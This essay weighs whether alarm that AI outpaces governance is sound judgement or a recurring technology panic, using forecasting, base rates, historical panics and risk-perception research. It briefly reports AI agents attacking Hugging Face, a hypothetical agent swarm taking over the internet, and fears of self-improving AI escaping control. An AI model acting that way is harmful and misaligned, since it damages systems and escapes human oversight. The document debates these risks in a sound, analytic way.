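# Is the Worry That AI Is Outrunning Governance Good Judgement or a Familiar Fear of the New?

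## What does the worry claim, and what would make it good judgement?

People who worry that artificial intelligence (AI) is outrunning governance believe that AI systems gain abilities faster than lawmakers, regulators and other institutions learn to understand and check them. Some of these people run the companies that build the systems. Their critics consider the worry a technology panic, meaning public alarm out of proportion to the harm a new technology does.

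The dispute sharpened in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind agreed. *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, in The Indian Express, reports that the investor David Sacks told the companies to stop pretending that their motive was purely altruistic. Others objected to the alarm itself. Kitson (2026), in *Don't panic! It's always been like this!*, recalled that newspapers in the 1940s described the first electronic computers as a monster that might soon be in control. Pitcher (2026), in *AI alarmism is all too human*, saw the alarm about AI as a mixture of end-times hysteria and Luddism.

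### Four premises

As a single sentence the worry is hard to test, because a person can agree with half of it. It contains four premises, and each can be true or false:

1. AI capability is rising fast (the speed premise).
2. Institutions adapt more slowly than AI capability rises (the lag premise).
3. The resulting governance gap, meaning the distance between what AI systems can do or what people use them for and what institutions can understand, check and correct in time, leads to serious harm (the harm premise).
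4. Nobody can repair that harm afterwards (the irreversibility premise).

Public statements usually combine several of these claims. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories wrote that the companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, that capabilities could then accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and that the world lacks the tools to slow this down. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan divide the letter into three claims: the companies are close to fully automating AI research, such automation would be dangerous, and building an option to slow it is a good response. The third is advice, which a person can take while doubting the first two. Fist and Khan come close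 to doing this, since they admit substantial uncertainty but still recommend preparations that would have few downsides if the risks proved overblown.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, for example, accept that AI is progressing rapidly but deny that serious harm follows from this. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* they expect AI's effects on society to come gradually "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly", because several steps separate a capability from its effects. A developer has to turn the model into a product, users have to learn to work with it, and organisations and laws have to adapt. These steps can be slow. Air traffic control still runs on mid-20th-century technology, although everyone can see the harm in the delay. On this account, slow institutions hold back diffusion, the spread of a technology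 into everyday use, and so provide some of the time that worried people say is missing.

The argument works better for jobs than for crime. As the two acknowledge in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, an attacker does not have to wait for a company to reorganise itself. For misuse they rely on a different argument, about whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability and how much society invests in its defences. They expect real risks to schools, hospitals and power grids, and do not expect a smooth transition. Narayanan wrote in September 2026 that rising capability need not be bad for safety as long as people keep enough points of oversight in the process. He has also said that this balance could break under full recursive self-improvement, a closed loop in which AI systems build their successors. This makes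 the closed loop a crux, a question whose answer would change at least one side's mind.

Serious harm is also different from irreparable harm. A column in The Irish Times, *‘I told you so’ will be too late* (2026), describes three futures. In one, the worries prove grossly exaggerated. In another, a survivable disaster forces governments to act, as the disaster over the drug thalidomide led Britain to regulate medicines in the 1960s. In the last, a catastrophe leaves no chance to apply its lessons. Thalidomide did permanent damage to the people it injured, but society could still correct its course, and the irreversibility premise is about whether society can do that. Amodei's own near-term example, a swarm of AI agents that takes over much of the internet and does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, might still leave society able to recover, while human extinction would not.

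### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

The lag premise is much older than AI. In 1922, the American sociologist William F. Ogburn described "cultural lag", in which an invention changes how people live or work, and the customs and laws that suited the old conditions take years to adjust. For example, factory machines injured workers, but American states were slow to copy the compensation plan that Germany had by 1884. The idea stayed popular into the 1950s even though critics found it subjective, according to *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*. Their criticism still has some force because, as the encyclopedia entry *Cultural Lag* points out, parts of a culture can change at different speeds without one of them being "behind". Calling the law behind assumes that it should go where the technology is going.

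Writers on regulation use the term "pacing problem" for the claim that technology changes faster than the laws and institutions meant to govern it. A 2018 essay in The Bridge quotes Larry Downes's 2009 version, that technology changes exponentially while social, economic and legal systems change incrementally. People who agree that this lag exists can still disagree about whether it is bad. The same essay sees merit in calling it a "pacing benefit", because slow regulators cannot hold back useful inventions, but accepts that some technologies could do enough harm to need oversight.

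Margan observes in *The Pacing Problem Unplugged Part 1* that rules normally trail inventions, and that regulators often wait on purpose because early rules may stifle something useful or waste effort on a technology that soon fizzles out. Margan reserves the term "pacing problem" for a lag that is "inordinate and unreasonable". Amodei, in an earlier essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, also concedes that legislatures often have good reasons to be slow. He objects that the delay is out of proportion to the pace of AI, which he thinks could go from an amusing toy to the equal of "a country of geniuses" in the several years that Congress can take to act. A critic can fairly ask for evidence of that disproportion, since law comes after nearly every technology.

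David Collingridge described a related difficulty in 1980: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?*, 2012). Once the need is apparent, he argued, change has become expensive and slow. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells his example of the car. In 1908 engineers and lawmakers could easily have altered the design and use of cars, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. Decades later everybody knew about both, but by then so many other things depended on the car that changing it meant changing them too.

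If Collingridge was right, an early warning will nearly always look poorly supported, because the evidence for it does not exist yet. He proposed giving up on prediction and preferring decisions whose mistakes can be found quickly and undone cheaply. Croy objects that this requires the foresight Collingridge rules out. Making a decision easy to correct costs money, and a developer who can predict nothing can't decide how much to spend, since the coming mistakes may be trivial or rare. Croy argues instead that foresight comes in degrees. The effects of the electric car in 1990, for example, were far easier to forecast than those of the car in 1908.

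Amodei tells the recent history of AI in Collingridge's terms. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, the exact form of the risks was unclear, so a detailed law would probably have missed them, and Anthropic chose to ask for transparency. By 2026 he judged the risks definite enough for binding rules. Whether he picked the right moment depends on how much foresight people had at each date, which Croy describes as a matter of degree.

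### Four verdicts on a warning

When people look back at a warning and ask whether the warner was right, they may be asking whether the harm happened, whether the evidence at the time justified the warning, whether the warner's probabilities are well calibrated, or whether the warning was worth acting on.

A weather forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain for Saturday is also giving dry weather a 70% chance. If Saturday stays dry, it would be careless to call the forecast a false alarm, because the forecaster considered dry weather more likely.

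Whether the forecast was justified depends on the evidence the forecaster had by Friday evening. If rain had followed about three in ten of the similar weather maps in the records, 30% was the right figure to announce, whatever happened on Saturday. A neighbour who promised a dry day because of a dream was correct but had no good reason to expect one.

A forecaster is calibrated if the stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so that it rains on about three in ten of the days given a 30% chance of rain. Calibration is a property of a long record, so one dry Saturday is almost no evidence for or against it. Ten dry days out of ten at 30% would be much stronger evidence of poor calibration, since a calibrated forecaster would see such a run less than 3% of the time if the days were independent. Forecasts can also be justified but poorly calibrated, as may happen when someone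 reasons carefully from a faulty barometer.

Whether to act also depends on the stakes. Suppose a couple plan an outdoor wedding, a tent costs $500, and rain without a tent would do $5,000 of damage. If the chance of rain is 30%, the expected loss without a tent is $1,500, so hiring one is a sensible decision even if the day turns out to be dry.

People quickly lose sight of these distinctions when the subject is AI. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* reports that Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity within a decade above 10%. If his estimate is not far above 10%, he considers survival much more likely than extinction, so humanity's survival over those ten years would not prove him wrong. Critics can still challenge the estimate on the evidence he has now.

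### Scoring forecasts

The usual measure of a set of forecasts is the Brier score, which takes its name from the meteorologist Glenn Brier. For each forecast, take the stated probability, subtract the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), and square the result. The score is the average of these squares:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (probability − outcome)²

Lower is better. Zero is perfect, and a person who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25. Here are three forecasters over the same three days:

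| Day | Outcome | Careful forecaster | Alarmist | Dismisser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | dry (0) | 30%: 0.09 | 90%: 0.81 | 5%: 0.0025 |
| Tuesday | rain (1) | 80%: 0.04 | 90%: 0.01 | 5%: 0.9025 |
| Wednesday | dry (0) | 60%: 0.36 | 90%: 0.81 | 5%: 0.0025 |
| Brier score | | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.30 |

The alarmist was nearly perfect on Tuesday, and the dismisser was nearly perfect on the other two days. Over all three days, each did worse than someone who said 50% every time.

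A good Brier score takes more than calibration. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone choose a day for a picnic. That forecaster's score is 0.21, while the score of one who could tell wet days from dry ones would approach zero.

The score also barely separates a person who recognises the risk of a rare disaster from one who denies it. If an event happens once in a hundred trials, a person who always gives it a 1% chance will average 0.0099, and a person who always calls it impossible will average 0.0100. Over a short record in which the disaster never happens, the person who denies the risk will even have the better score.

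### Base rates and new evidence

A sensible forecast often starts from a base rate, which is how often something happens in a class of similar cases. If it rains on six of the thirty days in a typical June, the base rate of rain for a June day is 20%. The set of past cases behind that figure is the reference class, and choosing it takes judgement. Counting only June days with a westerly wind would give a different rate. The choice can decide the argument about AI in advance, because someone who groups AI with novels and video games will start from a much lower probability of serious harm than someone who groups it with nuclear weapons.

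New evidence then changes the estimate by an amount that depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the rival is true. Suppose the barometer falls before 60% of wet days and 15% of dry ones. The ratio is 60 to 15, or 4. The base rate of 20% means the odds of rain are 1 to 4. Multiplying by 4 makes the odds even, so a falling barometer raises the chance of rain from 20% to 50%. If the barometer fell before the same share of wet and dry days, the ratio would be 1 and a fall would not change the estimate.

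Public alarm can be judged in the same way as the barometer. If people take fright at almost every new technology, then alarm is about as probable when the technology is harmless as when it is dangerous. Its likelihood ratio is near 1, so it should not raise anyone's estimate of the danger. It should not lower the estimate either, which critics who list old panics tend to miss.

### A familiar fear can be correct

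The worry can therefore be both a familiar fear and good judgement. Calling it a familiar fear explains why people worry, while calling it good judgement is a claim about how well their belief fits the evidence. Treating a belief's origin as proof that it is false is the genetic fallacy. A child may avoid a river because of a fairy tale about a water spirit and still be right that the river is dangerous.

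The Prospect article traces the idea of murderous machines through *Frankenstein* (1818), Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* (1872) and Karel Čapek's play *RUR* (1920), and accuses the AI industry of exploiting these stories. It also grants that AI already does harm and that malicious people could use it to wreak havoc, perhaps even to help build biological weapons. The literary history helps explain why people are receptive to talk of extinction, but the risk of a biological weapon depends on what the systems can do and who can get hold of the materials.

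The origins of a belief do matter. A debunking argument holds that a belief is unjustified because what causes people to hold it has nothing to do with its truth. If the argument succeeds, other people should stop treating the belief as evidence, but they still have to look at whatever evidence exists apart from it. For example, Amodei cites the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which happened regardless of why people worry about AI.

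Likewise, a motive is a reason to check a claim but doesn't show whether the claim is true, and both sides have motives. Companies that warn about AI may hope to gain from the rules they ask for. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown because he wants the United States to stay ahead of China, while China's foreign ministry called the warnings "fearmongering". Trump's interest in winning a race is a reason to check what he says about the danger, just as Amodei's interest in sales is a reason to check what Amodei says.

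## What does the history of technology panics show about AI?

Critics who call the worry about AI a technology panic usually argue from history. New technologies have alarmed people for centuries, and most of the old alarms look silly now, so the critics expect this one will too. Better versions of the argument also explain how a new technology comes to alarm people whether or not it is dangerous.

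### How a panic runs its course

*The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) describes such a process, starting with radio. Americans owned 1.5 million radios in 1923 and 44 million by 1940, so parents had seen radio reach nearly every home within a generation. In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston reported on hundreds of children aged 6 to 16, more than half of whom she considered severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and at the cinema. She compared their habit to an alcoholic's drinking. Many parents today would rather their children listened to a radio play than used a phone.

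Orben, a psychologist, divides the cycle of technology panics into four stages and calls the first panic creation. A technology spreads quickly, and people connect it with a trend that already troubles them, such as youth crime. Many also assume that technology shapes society and that society has little influence over technology. In a study Orben cites, 53% of policymakers agreed that technology is an autonomous force that nobody can stop.

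In the next stage, political outsourcing, politicians win attention by standing up to a new industry but leave the search for a remedy to scientists. In the 1950s the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for maladjusted children, and Senator Estes Kefauver made a name for himself by investigating them. Restrictions on comics followed, but teenage aggression remained a problem, and people have since blamed it on video games and song lyrics.

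The scientists then start from scratch. They have no theory that carries over from one technology to the next, so they first ask whether the new one harms children in general. They consider only later that the effect may depend on the child and the content, or that troubled children may be the ones who seek the technology out. Researchers have asked about addiction to radio, comics, television, video games and social media in turn. In the last stage, their evidence comes too late to guide policy, a newer technology draws the public's attention, and the cycle starts again.

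In *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, a 2023 report for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, Grady and Castro applied a similar cycle to generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or music on request. In their version, trust gives way to rising panic, fears deflate as the public gets used to the tool, and then everyone moves on. They traced this cycle for printed books, recorded sound and film. Newspapers of the 1920s blamed jazz for suicides and murder, and a Heidelberg physician blamed the jazz age for tooth decay. In 1916 Herbert Samuel, the British Home Secretary, attributed much of the rise in youth crime to films. In 1932, as Home Secretary again, he told Parliament that the cinema prevented more crime than it caused. Grady and Castro placed generative AI at the rising panic stage and advised legislators to put off any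 law aimed directly at it until the cycle had ended.

Fears about machines at work have a similar history. Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth (2015), in *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth*, identify three recurring anxieties: that machines will take people's jobs, that technology will dehumanise them (once through factory drudgery, now perhaps through having no work at all), and that technological progress is coming to an end. Large-scale technological unemployment did not happen in the Industrial Revolution. Economists of the time did not foresee the new industries, in which a handloom weaver's children could become engineers or telegraph operators. Later forecasts also failed. In 1995 the writer Jeremy Rifkin approvingly cited a union leader who expected that within thirty years, a period that has now passed, as little as 2% of the world's labour force could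 produce everything people needed.

These histories make a serious case. Alarm regularly follows new technologies, and politicians, newspapers, threatened industries and professional critics can gain from it even when the technology is harmless. It also fades with familiarity. *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* reports that personal experience with a technology makes people less likely to believe that it corrupts the young. Alarmed people also tend to forget earlier alarms. Tristan Harris, a critic of social media, claimed that nobody was upset when bicycles appeared, but Grady and Castro point out that newspapers of the time said bicycles drove people insane.

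Given this history, a careful sceptic can argue that the alarm about AI should carry much less weight, and that anyone who thinks this time is different must explain how. The sceptic need not conclude that AI is safe. *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* (2026) takes roughly this position. Portable cameras, drones and wearable devices all went through privacy panics before people accepted them, so it would not be surprising if some of the present concerns about AI faded too.

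### What the sceptics' own sources concede

Evidence did not settle the public's worry in any of Orben's cases. People stopped worrying about radio because television arrived, not because researchers had established whether it harmed children. The sceptic can reply that the children who listened to radio grew up, and that somebody would have noticed if crime dramas had seriously harmed half of them. This is a good argument against large harms, but it does not rule out small ones.

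Orben, whose account of technology panics is the best known, doesn't recommend ignoring the next alarm. She thinks somebody will eventually invent a technology that really is harmful, and she fears that research is too slow to catch it. She therefore shares a premise of the worry about AI, that technology develops faster than society's response to it.

The cycle that Grady and Castro describe is hard to test because it has no timetable. By their account, fears about novels lasted for most of the 19th century. More than three years after their article, the fear of AI has not subsided, and the heads of leading AI companies have voiced it too. This is consistent with both a long panic and a real danger. A legislator who followed the advice to wait for the end of the cycle might never act, because the fear of a real hazard might never subside. Grady and Castro also concede that some past fears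 failed to come true because society and markets adapted and reduced the risks. Their account of film describes many such adaptations, including censorship boards, age ratings and outright bans, although they write elsewhere that policymakers did little to restrict the earlier technologies.

Mokyr and colleagues also note that factories wiped out the handloom weavers and frame knitters quite rapidly after 1815. By one estimate they cite, British real wages were less than 30% higher in the mid-1850s than in the 1780s, and many estimates suggest that wages took longer than an average working lifetime to reflect productivity gains. A weaver was therefore right to fear for his own living, even if his grandchildren would be better off. Institutions were also slow to respond. A book of parliamentary evidence published in 1837 still described factory machines stripping children's fingers to the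 bone.

Mokyr and colleagues find it "frighteningly plausible" that this time, with AI, will be different. The machines of the Industrial Revolution replaced strength and dexterity, but they could not read, compare or reason, so people had other work to move to. Mokyr and colleagues add that others have made this prediction before and been wrong. But they name the difference and explain why it bears on the harm, as the sceptic asks of anyone who claims an exception.

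### Embellished panics

Some of the most popular stories about technology panics are partly or wholly untrue. Critics of AI alarm like to cite the Luddites, who broke textile machines between 1811 and 1816. According to Mokyr and colleagues, later writers have greatly exaggerated how far fear of machines drove the Luddites. In Nottingham the workers cared more about low wages and working practices than about the machines, and in Lancashire the machines were a convenient target in a dispute with employers. Only the wool-croppers of Yorkshire clearly set out to slow mechanisation.

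Another favourite has a Paris audience in 1896 fleeing from a film of an approaching train. Grady and Castro themselves call it a myth.

Some stories about early fears of trains are legends. In one German story, a board of Bavarian doctors warned in the 1830s that the speed of railway travel would cause brain disease, and recommended high fences to protect onlookers. The sociologist Bernward Joerges tried to trace the doctors' opinion for *Expertise Lost* (1994) but found no original. The story that Victorians expected women's wombs to fly out when a train reached fifty miles an hour has no known Victorian source.

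Lists of technology panics seldom include the sensible fears people had about railways, because those fears were correct. A locomotive fatally injured the politician William Huskisson at the opening of the Liverpool and Manchester line in 1830. In 1842 at least fifty passengers died near Versailles, many of them in burning carriages with locked doors. After a runaway train killed 80 people at Armagh in 1889, Parliament made better brakes and signalling compulsory.

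### Alarms that people ignored

The opposite mistake is a missed alarm, a harm that came without warning or after people ignored a warning. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) is the second of two volumes about such hazards.

Asbestos is the classic case of regulation lagging behind a warning. In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that asbestos dust was injuring workers. Britain introduced its first rules on the dust in 1931 and banned the last common form of asbestos in 1999. Because the diseases take decades to develop, thousands of people in Britain still die each year from past exposure.

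Warnings about leaded petrol came almost at once. In 1924, five workers at a New Jersey refinery died after handling the lead additive, several of them delirious. The following year, medical experts including Yandell Henderson and Alice Hamilton warned that exhaust fumes would slowly poison the public. Companies resumed sales after a short pause, and the United States did not fully ban the fuel for road vehicles until 1996. The case, to which the European Environment Agency devotes a chapter, qualifies Collingridge's example of the car, because some people had foreseen the harm from lead by 1925, when change was still easy, but others overruled them.

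The case of CFCs, gases once common in spray cans and refrigerators, ended better. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation. Manufacturers dismissed this as speculation. British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed to phase the gases out.

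The agency chose its cases because somebody had ignored a warning, so they are no more representative than a list of silly panics. But they show that early, well-founded warnings about a profitable technology can go unheeded for decades.

### Counting the false alarms

The editors of the agency's first volume invited industry representatives to send them false alarms, cases in which precautions had proved unnecessary, and received no suitable examples. For the second volume, Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, made a proper search. They looked through the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", interviewed experts, and compiled 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. They accepted a case as genuine only if regulators had acted on the suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67% or more,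 that the risk was not there. Four cases passed. Their full list divides as follows:

| Verdict of Hansen and Tickner | Cases | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | acid rain, damage to the ozone layer |
| Evidence still unsettled | 32 | mobile phones, genetically modified organisms |
| Alarm, but no regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism, coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Critics defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | nuclear power |
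| Trade-off between two risks | 6 | nitrites in cured meat |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | swine flu (1976), saccharin, food irradiation, southern corn leaf blight |

The swine flu case began when twelve soldiers at a base in New Jersey fell ill and one died. The virus resembled the one that had killed tens of millions in 1918 and 1919, and President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population. About 40 million Americans had received the vaccine when the authorities stopped the programme over cases of a rare nerve disease. The epidemic never came, but the warning may still have been justified. Hansen and Tickner doubt that the decision to vaccinate was wrong, given what scientists knew and how many lives might have been at stake.

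Some critics reject the count. Cox (2007), responding to an earlier version of the study in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that its criteria label highly uncertain risks as real, for instance by treating a doubtful statistical association as a proven cause. The Scientific Alliance, a British advocacy group, complained in an article on the Cambridge Network site that the definition excludes every scare on which no regulator acted. Hansen and Tickner list the MMR vaccine as an unregulated alarm and report that large studies found no link with autism, so the Alliance is wrong to say that they consider the question open. But its complaint about the definition is fair. Frightened parents kept their children from a safe vaccine, and most people would call that a false alarm whether or not regulators acted.

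The result depends heavily on such choices. Under the strict definition, 4 of the 88 cases (about 5%) are false alarms. If every unsettled or unregulated case also turned out to be a false alarm, the figure would be 47 of 88 (53%). That is surely too high, because the unregulated cases include the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many of its users.

Even a perfect count of these cases would not give a base rate. Most of the 88 came from a handful of works by critics of regulation, such as the American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times*. The sample therefore leaves out warnings that nobody disputes and alarms that faded before anyone wrote about them. It can support a narrower finding, that people who call an alarm false are often mistaken or premature. Hansen and Tickner also conclude that false alarms are rare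 compared with missed ones, but they have no basis for this comparison because the agency deliberately gathered the missed alarms separately.

Allan Mazur of Syracuse University had a better sample. He took 31 public controversies over the health risks of technology between 1948 and 1971 from a collection that another researcher had published in 1977, before the outcome of many of them was clear. According to *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of his book in Resources, Mazur judged that 18 of the warnings (58%) were valid and 13 were not. However, the sample included only warnings that had grown into public controversies, and a warning counted as valid if the threat to health was real, even if it was not very large.

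Mazur also looked for signs that could have distinguished valid warnings from false ones at the time, which was the study's purpose according to a grant summary on Grantome. Valid warnings came more often from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than from a government agent or an advocacy group. Warnings that their sources or journalists hyped were valid about as often as the rest.

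### From past fears to this one

The simplest sceptical argument is that past fears of technology were wrong, the worry about AI is a fear of technology, and so it is wrong too. In a 2024 essay on what he called the "coffeepocalypse" argument, the blogger Scott Alexander examined what such reasoning could establish. People once feared coffee, and coffee turned out to be fine. The example proves that fears can be mistaken, which nobody denies. To show that they usually are, a critic needs a fair sample of past fears. But people collect old panics because they are funny in hindsight, so their lists will consist of false alarms however many other fears were justified.

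The sceptic's best answer is that the examples are meant to illustrate the mechanism Orben describes, not to serve as a sample. That mechanism can be real even if the examples are hand-picked. It is a good reason to discount the alarm, but it doesn't show that the technology is harmless.

#### Harms that somebody prevented

Some fears look wrong only because people acted on them. Writers on disasters call this the preparedness paradox. In 1994 a group of American critics of environmental regulation called damage to the ozone layer a false alarm, which is why it is on Hansen and Tickner's list. By then governments were already phasing out CFCs under the Montreal Protocol. In 2009 NASA scientists simulated a world without that agreement, and in the simulation two-thirds of the ozone layer was gone by 2065.

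The millennium bug is more contested. Many old computer programs stored the year as two digits and would have confused 2000 with 1900. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. Many programmers credit the repairs. The economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that much of the money was wasted, since countries and organisations that had done little fared about as well as those that had done a lot. Defenders of the repairs reply that those that did little relied less on old software and benefited from corrections suppliers had already made. Some bugs that slipped through were serious. A hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated pregnant women's ages, and more than 150 women received incorrect results from a test for Down's syndrome. The fault was probably real and the response larger than necessary.

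Sceptics rightly complain that anyone can use the preparedness paradox to excuse a failed warning. The explanation needs independent evidence of what would have happened without preventive action. Atmospheric chemistry provides this for the ozone layer, and comparisons between countries provide some of it for the millennium bug. No such evidence supports the warnings about novels, and the predicted wave of murders and suicides did not come even though hardly anyone restrained the novelists.

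#### Choosing the reference class

The base rate of grave harm is close to zero for novels, comics and video games, but more than half of the warnings were valid in the health controversies Mazur studied. A worried person might prefer to compare AI with technologies whose builders warned of mass death, and would expect to find a frightening rate of harm.

That class has a mixed record. In 1945 James Franck and other scientists on the atomic bomb project warned of a nuclear arms race. The arms race came, but no nuclear war has followed so far. In the 1970s the biologists who had learned to splice genes paused some of their own experiments for fear of creating new diseases, then resumed under safety rules, and no epidemic resulted. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, warned in 2000 that self-replicating machines might destroy the living world, and nobody has built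 one yet. These cases are too few, and their outcomes too disputed, to calculate a percentage from this class either.

It makes more sense to group technologies by how they would cause harm, which means splitting the worry about AI into parts. Fears that chatbots will spoil children's minds closely resemble earlier fears in Orben's cycle, and should be discounted accordingly. Fears about jobs belong with the history of mechanisation, in which the total amount of work held up but particular groups suffered badly. AI systems that break into computers belong with other hacking tools, some of which have done great damage. A sceptic may object that with enough splitting, AI ends up in a class of its own, where no base rate applies. To prevent this, each split should rest on a difference that affects the harm, as the one proposed by Mokyr and colleagues does, and not just on AI being new or astonishing,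 since radio was too.

#### The record that nobody could write

No reference class can include a case of human extinction, because nobody would be left to record it. If the inhabitants of each of 1,000 planets developed ten technologies, each with a 10% chance of killing them all, about 349 of the populations would survive. Historians on all 349 planets could truthfully write that none of their ten technologies had caused extinction, but a reader who took this for a fair sample would badly underestimate the risk.

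There are two good replies. The first is that the selection effect hides only extinction. Disasters that kill a tenth or half of humanity leave plenty of survivors to record them, and if technology often came close to killing everyone, history should contain some of these. No technological accident has come anywhere near that scale. The second is that survival can be evidence of safety. If we add another 1,000 planets where the technologies carry no risk, all of them survive. A historian who is equally likely to be on any of the 1,349 surviving planets then has a 74% chance of living on a safe one, although half of the planets were dangerous to begin with. Philosophers disagree about whether she may reason this way about her own existence. The lack of past extinctions is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems, but it still deserves some weight.

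#### A rule that nearly always works

Suppose the sceptic is right on all these points and grave dangers are rare among new technologies. A commentator could then build up an excellent record by calling every alarm a panic, without examining a single technology. Alexander's earlier essay *Heuristics That Almost Always Work* (2022) describes a similar case, in which a security guard hears noises at night and always decides that it is the wind. He is right more than 99% of the time, but he is useless because the owner hired him for the one night when it is a burglar.

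The sceptic can reverse the story. A guard who calls the police at every noise is no more informative than a rock with "burglar" painted on it. Like the guard who ignores every noise, he fails because he never checks. The number of needless calls the owner should accept depends on how much a burglary would cost, but that is a question about how to act rather than about the evidence for a burglar.

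### What alarm is worth as evidence

A calculation with invented figures shows how much the mere existence of alarm should change anyone's mind. Suppose that 5% of new technologies are gravely dangerous, and that people raise a general alarm about 95% of the dangerous ones and 60% of the harmless ones. Out of 2,000 technologies, that gives:

| | Gravely dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
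| General alarm | 95 | 1,140 | 1,235 |
| No alarm | 5 | 760 | 765 |
| Total | 100 | 1,900 | 2,000 |

Of the 1,235 technologies that cause alarm, 95 are dangerous, so alarm raises the probability of danger from 5% to about 7.7%. The increase is small because the base rate is low and the likelihood ratio is only 95% to 60%, or about 1.6.

The same arithmetic surprises people in medicine. Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* gives the example of a test that never misses a disease and gives a false positive for only 1% of healthy people. If one person in a thousand has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 9% chance of having it.

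In the table's imaginary world, 12 of every 13 alarms are false, so a sceptic can cite many of them. Yet a technology that causes alarm is still somewhat more likely to be dangerous than one picked at random. The most reassuring sign is a lack of alarm, since only 5 of the 765 technologies that worried nobody, or 0.7%, are dangerous.

A sceptic can dispute the 95% figure. Asbestos and leaded petrol worried a few doctors and inspectors for years while most of the public took little notice, yet comic books caused an uproar. Perhaps people panic about conspicuous novelties and overlook the duller things that kill them. If people raised a general alarm about only 40% of the dangerous technologies and still about 60% of the harmless ones, an alarm would be evidence of safety, lowering the probability of danger from 5% to about 3.4%.

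This is the best argument for treating a panic as reassuring, but nobody has collected the data it needs, and the existing data give it little support. Mazur found that hyped warnings were valid about as often as the others. If that holds, the likelihood ratio of hype is close to 1, and a person who gives a warning a 5% chance of being valid should keep that estimate after learning that it was hyped.

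A warning raises the estimate a lot only if people rarely give it about harmless technologies. If a more specific kind of warning came with 95% of dangerous technologies and 5% of harmless ones, it would raise the probability that a technology is dangerous from 5% to 50%. Mazur's results suggest looking for such warnings in ordinary research reports rather than in headlines.

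## Which biases distort the judgement, and how can a person check for them?

Public alarm is made up of many private judgements, and psychologists have studied how such judgements go wrong. They use "bias" to mean an error that tends in one direction. Critics of the worry about AI usually cite biases that make people overestimate danger, while those who share the worry cite biases that make people underestimate it. The same person can have both kinds.

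### Biases toward alarm

In *Rating the Risks*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1979) asked people to judge how risky 30 activities and technologies were, from power mowers to nuclear power. Students and members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, while experts on risk ranked it 20th. The experts' judgements closely followed annual deaths, but lay people's did so only loosely. The researchers could predict the lay judgements almost perfectly from how much dread a hazard inspired, how likely a mishap was to be fatal, and how many deaths people expected in a normal year and in a disastrous one.

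Slovic later reviewed this research in *Perception of risk* (1987). Two qualities explain much of the public's fear of a hazard. One is dread, which is strongest when a hazard feels catastrophic and beyond people's control. The other is unfamiliarity, which is strongest when a hazard is new and scientists understand it poorly. AI has both qualities, so people will probably fear it more than they fear cars, even if the two do equal harm.

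This may not always be a mistake. More than a quarter of the respondents expected nuclear power to kill at least 100,000 people in a disastrous year. The official safety study of the time put the worst credible accident at 3,300 prompt deaths, excluding later cancers, so the public's estimates were probably far too high. But annual deaths are a poor measure of the risk of a rare catastrophe. A technology that kills nobody for 99 years and a million people in the hundredth kills 10,000 people a year on average, yet the annual figures show no deaths until the final year. Someone who dreads it before then is responding, if crudely, to a danger that those figures leave out.

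A second source of alarm is the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated it in 1973 by reading out lists of names. Some lists contained 19 very famous women and 20 less famous men, and others the reverse. About four in five listeners wrongly thought the sex with the famous names was more numerous. Similarly, readers who can easily picture a rogue AI from films and news reports may overestimate how likely one is. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that describing AI systems in human terms adds to this bias by making speculative minds more vivid, but notes that nobody has yet established by how much.

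Status quo bias is an irrational preference for an option because it is the existing one. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a survey in which Californian electricity customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. Of the customers who already had a much more reliable supply than the others, 60.2% chose to keep it, and only 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the others had. Of the customers with the less reliable supply, 58.3% chose to keep it, and 5.8% chose the service that the first group had.

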